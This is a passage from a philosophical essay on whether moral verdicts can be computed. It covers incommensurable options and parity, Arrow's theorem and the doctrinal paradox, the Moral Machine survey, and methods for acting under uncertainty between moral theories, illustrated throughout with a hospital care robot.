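Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang instead uses that word for things with no common unit of measurement, which can still be easy to compare. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she points out that there may be no unit for measuring what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to your well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more.

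An obvious objection is that one career is better, or the careers are equal, and we just can't tell which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what information you could be missing about which drink tastes better to you.

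Chang admits that people don't have the same authority over which career is better. For such cases, she imagines an appointments committee that has studied everything written by two philosophers, Aye and Bea, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks such a careful judgement is positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. This argument is weaker than the one about drinks, because a committee can agree and still be wrong. But the drinks example is enough to show that a reasonable person's preferences can be incomplete.

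### Two measures and three options

Suppose Mrs Novak can no longer manage without help. Her family scores the arrangements open to her for health and for independence, in that order:

- A, a care home: (5, 3)
- B, her own flat, with more help from the robot: (3, 5)
- A+, the same care home, but with a better doctor and a room that has its own front door: (5.5, 3.5)

The family adopts the rule that one arrangement is better than another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A+ is better than A. But both A and A+ are better than B for health and worse for independence, so neither is better or worse than B under this rule.

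If the family treated A and B as equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, but under the rule it isn't. So no utility function can represent these preferences, even though there are only three options. A clerk can apply the rule by comparing pairs of scores, or without the scores by using a table with three rows: "A+ and A: the first is better", "A and B: neither", and "A+ and B: neither". So even if no single number can measure a value, an algorithm may still be able to handle it, because "neither" can be one of its outputs.

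The family's rule returns "neither" too often, however. Suppose another flat scored (9, 4.5). It would be far better than B for health and only slightly worse for independence, yet the rule would say that neither was better. A set of utility functions does better here than either one function or none. Suppose each function gives health a weight w and independence the remaining weight, 1 − w:

$$u_w(\text{health},\ \text{independence}) = w \times \text{health} + (1-w) \times \text{independence}.$$

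The family knows of no reason to pick one exact weight, but they agree that any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable. They count one arrangement as better than another if it scores higher at every weight in this range.

| Arrangement | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 3) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| B (3, 5) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| A+ (5.5, 3.5) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| The other flat (9, 4.5) | 5.85 | 6.75 | 7.65 |

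A+ scores higher than A at every weight, and the other flat scores higher than all of them. But B scores higher than A+ at 0.3 and lower at 0.5 and 0.7, so neither of those two is better than the other. The clerk only needs to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between two scores changes at a constant rate as the weight w increases. The method also shows how much improvement is enough, since raising A's scores by more than 0.8 on both measures would make it better than B.

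Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, discusses Joshua Gert's proposal to give each item a range of values instead of a single number, and to count one item as better than another if its whole range lies above the other's. She argues that the proposal fails, and the care homes show one problem with it. A ranges from 3.6 to 4.4 and A+ from 4.1 to 4.9. Because these ranges overlap, Gert's rule would not count A+ as better, although it is better than A in both respects. The set of functions avoids this problem because each function scores both arrangements at the same weight.

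Incomplete preferences can still guide choices that involve luck. Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about this, which one can adapt to the care homes. Let B+ be the original flat with small improvements, at (3.5, 5.5). A coin will decide where Mrs Novak lives, and she can choose between two deals:

- X gives her A+ if the coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails.
- Y gives her B if it lands heads and A if it lands tails.

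Whichever way the coin lands, the outcome of X is not better than the outcome of Y. But X is certain to give her one of the improved arrangements, and Hare thinks she should take it. The set of functions supports this view, since the expected value of X is 4.5 and that of Y is 4.0 at every weight.

### Vague or on a par

The family had to choose the range from 0.3 to 0.7. If they had chosen 0.4 to 0.6, A+ would have beaten B at every weight. John Broome and others think that cases like this involve vagueness rather than incommensurability. "Better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. The table can also be read this way, with each weight as one acceptable way of making "better" precise. The program returns the same result on either reading.

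But vagueness is a problem in borderline cases. If it is vague whether a weight of 0.38 is acceptable, a program that draws an exact line gives a definite answer where morality has none. Someone could add a fourth output, "unclear", but the program would then need an exact line between the clear and unclear cases. Vagueness is a better objection to the claim about verdicts than the lack of a single scale. However, the same objection applies to a program for recognising bald men, and few people would conclude that baldness depends on more than hair.

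Chang rejects both readings of the hard cases. She thinks that options like A and B can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Options on a par are comparable and differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either. Parity differs from equality because A+ and A can both be on a par with B even though A+ is better than A.

Chang argues that such options are comparable, using the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one with almost no talent, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. She says one small difference of this sort can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series,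 including Michelangelo.

Chang's argument looks a lot like the argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald because one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. Elson argues in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that Chang can't escape the resemblance. If "comparable" is vague, her argument probably makes the same mistake as the one about hair. If it is precise, there may be an exact point in the series where comparability ends, and she begs the question by assuming there isn't. Elson's objection seems strong, but it doesn't affect the Small Improvement Argument, which already rules out a single number.

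### What people refuse to trade

Some people would say that the family should never have put independence on a scale. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods "protected values". In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator. In some versions he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In others he had to choose between the boy and another sick child. The versions also varied in which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

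Participants in one study judged an administrator who had to choose either between saving two children or between saving a child and keeping money. They thought better of him if he took a long time to choose between the children, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between the child and the money, even if he saved the child in the end. A utility function doesn't explain this reaction, because it ranks the options he could choose, while participants objected to his even considering the money.

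Economists often object that people who refuse to put a price on something still reveal one through their choices. Suppose a hospital says that it would never put a price on a life. It spends £1 million on fire doors, expecting them to save one life over twenty years, but turns down a sprinkler system that would cost £3 million for every life saved. It seems to value a life at somewhere between £1 million and £3 million. Economists are right that anyone with a limited budget who also spends money on other things can't be giving lives absolute priority. But these decisions reveal only a range of prices, which a set of utility functions can represent.

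The hospital also doesn't need to put a price on a life to avoid waste. If handrails would save more lives than the fire doors for the same cost, it should buy the handrails, and deciding this only requires comparing lives with lives. Economists need the price only to say how much the hospital should spend on safety in total.

The objection also treats buying and selling alike. Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks you can't have this kind of relationship unless you believe that companionship and money are incommensurable. He doesn't think companionship is worth more, since anyone who gave it up for money would then be acting against reason. Someone who would leave for enough money may live well in other ways but is not capable of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend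 on social conventions such as marriage. That may be so, but someone who has adopted such a convention still has a reason to refuse the money.

Giving the protected value an infinite utility would be a bad way to program this refusal, because any chance above zero of an infinite good has an infinite expected value. The program could not then prefer a 90% chance of saving the marriage to a 1% chance. A better method would be a rule that rejects certain kinds of offer before the program calculates anything, as Arkin's ethical governor vetoes forbidden attacks. The program would then give the answer Raz expects. The fact that it would not be anyone's companion is relevant to the claim about agents but not to the claim about verdicts.

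### Commitment

When a program returns "neither" for A and B, the result doesn't settle where Mrs Novak should live. Whether the program has failed to give a moral verdict depends on what justifies a choice. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no available option is better. On this view, the program can add that A and B are both permissible, unless A+ is also available, in which case A is not. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, neither A nor B is justified when they are the only options, and the program can output that. The claim about verdicts holds on both views, because the program can identify which acts are permissible. It still can't give Mrs Novak a reason to choose one permissible option over another.

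Chang thinks that a person can create a reason to choose an option by committing to it. *Hard Choices* distinguishes these "will-based" reasons from "given" reasons, which come from facts outside us. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. If the given reasons are on a par, the student can commit to caring for his mother, and he then has most reason to stay. Another student with the same given reasons might commit to the fight and have most reason to go. Chang says that people can also "drift" into an option without committing to it. She thinks that many people become lawyers this way, and that drifting isn't irrational.

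This limits what even a perfect algorithm could do for the student. Once he has committed himself to his mother, someone can add that commitment to the description of the case, and the algorithm can then give the answer that he should stay. Before he commits, there is no such answer to find. An algorithm that gave this answer because it predicted his commitment would be treating the commitment as already made.

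It is less clear that a machine couldn't make a commitment. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks that machines can never make something the best option by committing to it. But suppose the care robot has to choose between A+ and B on its own, picks B, and narrows its range of weights to between 0.3 and 0.35. B now beats A+ at every weight, and the robot will keep preferring the flat. This looks like a commitment, at least from the outside. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, would call it arbitrary picking, because a machine that changes its own objectives still lacks the autonomy to resolve the choice. That seems right for a robot whose programmer wrote "in case of doubt, lower w". But if people's commitments also have causes, Chang needs to explain why theirs are up to them and a machine's never could be.

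### The money pump

One objection to incomplete preferences is that they can cost you money, through what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose Mrs Novak has a place in the improved care home, A+. A trader offers her the flat, B, in exchange. Neither is better, so she may accept. The trader then offers her the ordinary care home, A, in exchange for the flat, and she may accept again. A+ is better than A, so she would pay £100 to go back to A+. She would then be where she started but £100 poorer, and the trader could begin again.

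Her preferences don't require these exchanges, but critics think rational preferences shouldn't even permit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites different replies. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that someone who keeps switching between two careers doesn't really have either, and that people often come to value what they have chosen. Broome says that by choosing B over A+, she has also chosen B over anything worse than A+, so she may change her mind later only if she disowns that choice.

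According to the encyclopedia, Chang replies that a commitment gives you a reason to stick to your choice. But in *Hard Choices* she says that you can undo a commitment "even in the next moment", so someone who commits and uncommits quickly enough could lose £100 as easily as anyone else.

Broome's reply suggests that a program could keep a list of every option given up and refuse anything worse than an option on the list. Mrs Novak may exchange A+ for B, but A+ then goes on the list. If someone then offers her A, she refuses because A is worse than A+, so she never ends up with something worse than she has given up. This rule makes her choices depend on her history. A neighbour who had lived in a flat like B all along could accept A, although they both face the same two options. Some people find this difference irrational, but it is no stranger than Mrs Novak having to keep a promise that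 her neighbour never made.

### Machines that return "neither"

Most AI systems still rate options with a single number. Wang describes how a driverless car selects its path at every time step by adding up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing the car in various scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. In another method, a computer eliminates every option that another option beats in some respect without being worse in any. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of policies for allocating livers in the United States. Sending livers further reaches sicker patients but takes longer and costs more. The researchers plotted the trade-offs between deaths, regional inequality and distance, and left policymakers to choose among the remaining policies.

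Wang argues that neither method can identify a hard choice. The weighted sum always rates one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, and the elimination method keeps too many options. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, the elimination method would keep both, because the cake is better as a dessert. It also can't distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones.

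This is a fair criticism of the two methods, but not of algorithms in general. A program with a set of utility functions can distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones. Options are equally good if they tie at every acceptable weight, and incommensurable if different weights favour different options. Wang explores an "ensemble" solution, and a simple version would give each weight in a set one vote, but someone still has to decide which weights to include.

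Wang treats language models as a separate case because they can consider several objectives and then describe a choice as hard. But when a model compares a holiday in Lisbon with one in Barcelona, it isn't choosing between them.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and ask a human being to decide, because she doesn't think a coin toss is an acceptable way to settle these hard choices. In a February 2026 interview, she told the student newspaper Cherwell that building such systems would be expensive but that AI won't share human values without them.

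Wang replies that asking a person isn't practical in many situations where AI systems have to decide. It would work well for Mrs Novak, because the robot could tell her that A+ is better for her health and the flat is better for her independence, and leave the decision to her. But a car that selects a new path many times a minute can't consult its passengers about each one. The engineers have to settle the weights in advance, so any commitment to a balance between the passengers' comfort and the safety of people crossing the road is theirs.

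## Many moral viewpoints and the problem of combining them

The passengers in a driverless car and the people crossing in front of it might have chosen different weights than its engineers did. This suggests another objection to computing ethics, which is that there are many moral viewpoints but a program has to give one answer. The problem for an algorithm depends on whether "many viewpoints" means that people disagree, that one person recognises several independent values, or that some reasons apply only to people in a particular position.

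### Disagreement, several values and standpoints

Disagreement alone doesn't count against the claim about verdicts. If a patients' representative thinks the care robot should accept Mrs Novak's refusal and her doctor thinks it should ask again, one of them may be wrong.

Isaiah Berlin held that basic values such as liberty and equality cannot be reduced to a single value and often conflict, even within one person's outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes this view from relativism, the view that all systems of values are equally true. According to *Pluralism and Coherence*, Berlin was a moral realist who thought that the conflicting values were all real. A pluralist of this kind can still believe that there is a right thing to do when liberty conflicts with equality. Bernard Williams, like Chang, denied that weighing such values against each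 other requires a common measure.

Williams also argued that people can rationally regret making the right choice. If the robot rightly calls the nurse, Mrs Novak has still lost some control over her life, and better health doesn't replace it. Thomas Hurka replies that someone who values only pleasure can have regrets too. If she gives ten units of pleasure to one person when she could have given five to another, the other still gets none. Either way, a program that prints only "call the nurse" leaves out the considerations that it overrode. It could print those too, so that the nurse knew what to apologise for.

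Thomas Nagel drew attention to agent-relative reasons, which hold only from a given standpoint. A father, for example, has a reason to pull his own daughter out of the water first that a stranger on the same beach lacks. Bentham's calculus can't represent such reasons, because it scores an outcome the same way whoever is acting. But a program can, if its input includes the agent. Being the girl's father is a non-moral fact, so the moral difference between him and the stranger still depends on a non-moral difference, as supervenience requires.

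A harder problem comes up when one program advises several people. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a fire breaks out at a campsite, and Ruth and Omar each have time either to spare their own child a small burn or to spare the other's child a large one. Whatever Omar does, Ruth's child is better off if Ruth helps her own child, and the same is true of Omar and his child. But if both parents help their own child, both children suffer large burns, and if both help the other's child, both suffer only small ones. A program that advised both parents would have to choose between what each has reason to do as a parent and what would be better for both children.

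*Do androids dream of being good people?* reports a similar result for self-driving cars. In a 2016 study, people tended to prefer cars that save as many lives as possible, but they would rather ride in one that protects its passengers at all costs. They also disapproved of regulations requiring cars to be programmed to save the most lives.

### A committee that goes round in circles

Suppose that the hospital asks a committee of three what its robots should do when a patient refuses a blood-pressure tablet. The members rank the options like this:

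| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' representative | Accept | Ask again | Call the nurse |
| Doctor | Ask again | Call the nurse | Accept |
| Chaplain | Call the nurse | Accept | Ask again |

The representative wants as little interference as possible. The doctor thinks most refusals pass within an hour, but that somebody should look into those that don't. The chaplain finds it degrading to have a machine repeat itself, so he would send a person or leave the patient in peace.

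The representative and the chaplain prefer accepting to asking again, so accepting wins by two votes to one. The representative and the doctor prefer asking again to calling the nurse, so asking again wins by the same margin. But the doctor and the chaplain prefer calling the nurse to accepting, so whichever option the committee adopts, a majority prefers a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

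Each member's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the committee first votes between accepting and asking again, and then puts the winner against calling the nurse, it will call the nurse. If it leaves accepting until last, it will accept. Such cycles are not especially common in a group this small. Of the 216 ways three people can rank three options without ties, 12 produce one.

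### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible method of turning individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
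- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. One proof uses the pattern of the committee's cycle:

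1. Call a set of people decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever they all do. By weak Pareto, everyone together is decisive.
2. Take any decisive set with more than one member and split it into two parts, P and Q. Suppose that everyone in P ranks the options like the representative, everyone in Q like the doctor, and everyone else like the chaplain.
3. All of P and Q prefer asking again to calling the nurse, so the group does too.
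4. If the group prefers asking again to accepting, it sides with Q against everybody else. If it doesn't, then accepting is at least as good as asking again, which is better than calling the nurse. So the group prefers accepting to calling the nurse, and it sides with P against everybody else.
5. By independence, P or Q will go on winning that comparison whatever people think of the third option. Similar steps extend this to every pair of options, so a smaller set is decisive.
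6. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

### Which condition to give up

One could require the method to work only for some rankings. The committee's options can be lined up by how much they interfere: accept, ask again, call the nurse. A person's ranking is "single-peaked" if they like options less the further those are from their favourite on either side. The representative and the doctor have such rankings, but the chaplain likes both ends better than the middle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings on the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no other order of the options would make all three rankings in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. This is because each option is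 someone's last choice, and the middle of three options is never last in a single-peaked ranking.

If the chaplain came to see asking again as a reasonable compromise between his first choice and accepting, the cycle would disappear and asking again would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's rankings in this direction.

Relaxing the demand for a ranking is less promising. Allan Gibbard showed that if only ties may be intransitive and the other conditions still hold, the result is an oligarchy whose members each have a veto. Few people want to drop weak Pareto either, since a committee could then overrule its members' unanimous preferences. But Amartya Sen showed that even this condition can conflict with giving each person a private sphere where their own wishes decide.

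Many voting methods give up independence. Under the Borda count, an option gets points for its place in each ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the committee's options tie at six each. Borda counting never leads to a cycle, but voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, B wins by 11 to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, A wins by 10 to 9. Borda is said to have answered that his method was intended for honest people. The danger is smaller in a program that combines moral theories, since whoever enters a theory's ranking need not favor that theory.

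Another way out is to collect more than rankings. Suppose that the committee members grade each option:

| Option | Representative | Doctor | Chaplain | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ask again | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Call the nurse | Terrible | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

The option of asking again now wins. Ranking options by their middle grade satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, but it assumes that the members mean the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ too much, a result similar to Arrow's applies again. This is also true if the members give numerical utilities instead of grades. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid the problem unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

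Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a method that satisfies everything we might want from a fair vote. There are still algorithms for combining votes, such as the Borda count and the middle grade. But Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", and deciding which of them to give up requires another value judgment.

### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

The committee could also vote on the reasons for an act. Suppose all three members agree that the robot should call the nurse against a patient's wishes if and only if the refusal is dangerous and the patient cannot decide for himself. They then consider Mr Adler, who has a fever and has refused an antibiotic.

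| Member | Is it dangerous? | Is he unable to decide? | Call the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Chaplain | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, and everyone agrees that the two premises together require a call, yet a majority opposes calling. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this "doctrinal paradox" in courts in 1986. In their example, judges vote on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether he is liable. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing this paradox from Christian List and Philip Pettit's discursive dilemma, which concerns the inconsistency of the majority's judgements taken together.

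The paradox rules out following the majority on every question when the questions are logically connected. List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can accept every consistent set of opinions, always return a consistent set, count everyone equally and treat every question the same way. The last condition is the easiest to drop. The committee can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, in which case the robot calls the nurse, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case it doesn't.

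Anyone who builds an algorithm from public opinion must choose whether to ask people about principles or about cases. The two surveys may support different algorithms even if every respondent is consistent.

### Forty million answers

In each session on the Moral Machine website, a visitor judged 13 hypothetical accidents in which a car could hit one of two groups. The groups differed in up to nine ways. For example, one might contain more people, younger people, or pedestrians crossing against the lights. Edmond Awad and colleagues used the answers, given in ten languages and 233 countries and territories, to estimate how much each difference mattered. In 2018 they reported that the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

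The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included much of Latin America. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster. The respondents chose to take part, and many were young men, so these figures don't show what each country's population as a whole thinks.

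A better sample wouldn't answer the objection that agreement with the majority doesn't make a verdict correct, but another theorem of Condorcet's partly does. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter, independently of the others, has a 55% chance of finding it. The majority in a group of 101 voters is then right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. So majority opinion could be good evidence of what is right without making it right. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often, and we can't tell from the count which situation we are in. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently. People who grow up in the same culture share many prejudices, as the clusters suggest, so a million answers from one region may be much weaker evidence than a million independent judgements.

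### Acting on several moral theories

Instead of asking the public, a designer could consult moral theories. If she is unsure which theory is true, she can give each a credence, meaning a probability that it is the true one. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended maximising expected choiceworthiness. One multiplies the value that each theory gives to an act by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

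$$EC(a)=\sum_i c_i\, v_i(a),$$

where cᵢ is the credence in theory i and vᵢ(a) is how choiceworthy the act a is according to it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of an old example. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it. Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

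If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5. Waiting has −8.4, because Hal has an 84% chance of dying before the delivery. So a utilitarian would tell him to steal. Suppose that the designer has a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in a strict theory that condemns all theft. On the strict theory, waiting is worth 0 and stealing is worth −k. Then

$$EC(\text{steal})=-4-0.2k \quad\text{and}\quad EC(\text{wait})=-6.72.$$

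Stealing is the better choice if k is less than 13.6. Hal should steal if a theft is as bad on the strict theory as one death is on the utilitarian theory, but he should wait if it is as bad as two deaths. Neither theory, however, contains an exchange rate between its wrongs and the other's. Treating stealing as infinitely wrong would be as bad an idea here as infinite weights were for protected values.

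One proposal is to rescale each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. With only two options, the theory with the higher credence then always wins, however much is at stake according to the other theory. The procedure would give a utilitarian's concern for Hal's life the same weight as her concern for his getting a biscuit. Setting the scales over a much larger set of options avoids this, but then the verdict on Hal depends on which other options are in the set.

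Nick Bostrom suggested a "moral parliament" instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the 80 utilitarian delegates could outvote the 20 strict ones, the utilitarians would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore imagines that delegates believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. The strict delegates might then agree to let Hal take the insulin if he leaves money for it, in return for votes on something they care about more. Delegates only need to know which outcomes matter most under their own theory, so the theories don't need a common scale. But the result depends on the bargaining rules, which none of the theories supplies.

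One could also treat theories as the voters in Arrow's theorem, each with its own ranking of the options. Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because a value's ranking of the same options can't change, as a person's can. A method for combining values therefore doesn't need to work for every possible set of rankings. This seems right, but majority voting among three theories would still produce a cycle if they happened to rank the robot's options as the committee does.

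### Planning with regrets

Voting among theories also raises a practical difficulty. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) say in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that an earlier voting system struggled to compare utilitarian scores with the "permissible" or "impermissible" verdicts of duty-based theories. They avoid the comparison by adapting a procedure of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

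In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Tossing the coin is the sensible choice, even if you lose and end up with nothing, because taking the apple means passing up a good chance of something far better.

The planning program of 2025 applies this idea to sequences of acts. It counts the objections to each plan's possible outcomes under each theory. An outcome is open to objection under a theory if a different plan could have led to a better outcome by that theory and was also the better choice by that theory before the outcome was known. The program multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each plan and picks the plan with the lowest total. Since it makes each comparison within one theory, it needs no exchange rate between theories. Users can also rank the theories, so that a higher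 one blocks objections from a lower one.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a longer version of Hal's story, in which the delivery is 200 minutes away. Every ten minutes without insulin he has a 60% chance of dying. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave her a large or small sum of money.

| Theories and their ranks | Plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
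| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal, leaving the larger sum | 0.147 |

Most of these results are sensible, and a total above zero is useful for marking a dilemma in which every plan is open to some objection. Kolker and colleagues suggest that compensation brings the total partway back down, but the run with compensation also ranks Carla's welfare lower. The ban adds 0.128 to the total and the milder rule adds 0.147, each compared with a run that has the same ranks but no rule about stealing, so the table doesn't show that paying Carla helps.

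Counting objections also brings back a kind of weighting. If the designers added "never trespass" as another theory of equal rank, there would be more objections to breaking in, even though the case was the same. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories and ranks to "stakeholders" (owners, regulators and the people affected). They recommend the program only for small problems because they expect its running time to grow exponentially.

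### Habermas and real dialogue

In most of these procedures, the people affected supply at most an opinion or a ranking. Jürgen Habermas thinks this is not enough, because a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, where anyone may speak, nobody is under pressure, and only the better argument counts. He criticises Kant's test because one person can carry it out alone, by asking what everyone could will.

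Habermas wants a real dialogue because people can be wrong about each other's interests, and even their own. Suppose Mrs Novak joins the hospital's committee. She says she doesn't mind if the robot asks twice, but hates it when the nurse comes, because her neighbours see the car. The chaplain, who had thought repeated questions were the greater indignity, changes his mind. When the doctor tells Mrs Novak about a patient who had a stroke, she finds she cares less about the neighbours than she had thought. A program that combined everyone's original rankings would have used opinions they no longer held.

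This is a strong objection to surveys like the Moral Machine. It may also defeat the claim about verdicts, depending on what "could agree" means. If a norm is valid because people *would* agree to it after an ideal discussion, there is already a fact about what they would say, and a good enough simulation might predict it. Habermas could reply that no single reasoner, human or machine, can be trusted to get this right, which is a reason to check the prediction by talking to people. If only *actual* agreement makes the norm valid, there is no correct verdict for an algorithm to give until people have finished talking. Sartre's student likewise had no answer until he committed himself. But this stricter reading has trouble with babies, future generations and people with severe dementia, who can't take part in the dialogue even though norms affect them.

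### Machines in the conversation

A computer can also help with the dialogue. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to select a statement. The members criticise it, and the system revises it in response. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

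Habermas might not have been satisfied, because the members write to the machine instead of arguing with one another, and agreeing with a well-drafted statement is different from being convinced by someone else's reasons. Arrow's theorem also applies to the system. Its voting rule always gives a ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a draft can change which of two others ranks higher. Still, the members can reject what the system writes, an option that people in a driverless car's path don't have.

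Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to make AI systems reflect many viewpoints instead of an average one. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished several ways to do this. If a user asks whether a carer may hide a tablet in a patient's tea, for example, a model could describe the range of reasonable answers, answer from a viewpoint the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in some population give it. Current models may start from too narrow a range. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models, and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses.

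Computers can do all of these things, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable or which population to match. Describing the range of opinion also doesn't settle what a robot holding a tablet and a cup of tea should do. Whatever it does will fit some viewpoints better than others.

### Why no algorithm is neutral

If Berlin is right that there are many real values, each case may still have a correct verdict, even if it is sometimes "neither option is better". Plurality then wouldn't rule out an algorithm, though it might make the right one hard to find. If several viewpoints are equally correct, the claim about verdicts fails as it stands, because some cases have no single correct output. One could repair it by making the viewpoint part of the input. The program would then report that hiding the tablet is wrong by the representative's standards and permissible by someone else's.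 Such reports might all be accurate, but they wouldn't settle which standards the robot should act on.

Because people hold many moral viewpoints, an algorithm can't settle moral disputes without taking sides, as Leibniz roughly hoped it could. Its designers have to decide who gets a vote, whether to ask about principles or cases, and how to compare one theory's stakes with another's. They can use a computer to work out what follows from each choice, publish their reasons and let the people affected object. But they can't leave the choice to a further neutral procedure. If the hospital's committee tried to choose by majority vote between the Borda count, middle grades and a moral parliament, its three members might rank those in a cycle too.

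## Whether moral understanding needs a body and a place among others

The members of the hospital's committee disagree about the care robot, but each of them has been ill at some time and has had to rely on other people. The robot hasn't. Some philosophers think that moral understanding requires embodied situatedness, which means having a body that can be hurt and a particular place among other people, from which one perceives and acts. At least four different claims lie behind this view:

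- Seeing what a situation calls for is a skill that people acquire by practice, not a conclusion that they infer from facts.
- Nobody can understand harm without having felt pain.
- A moral agent has to be alive and belong to a moral community.
- Obligations arise from a person's own relationships and vulnerability.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and they have different implications for machines. If a machine without a body can't acquire the skill of moral judgment, it will give wrong verdicts. If only living members of a community can be moral agents, a machine could give perfect verdicts and still not be a moral agent.

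### Judgement as a skill

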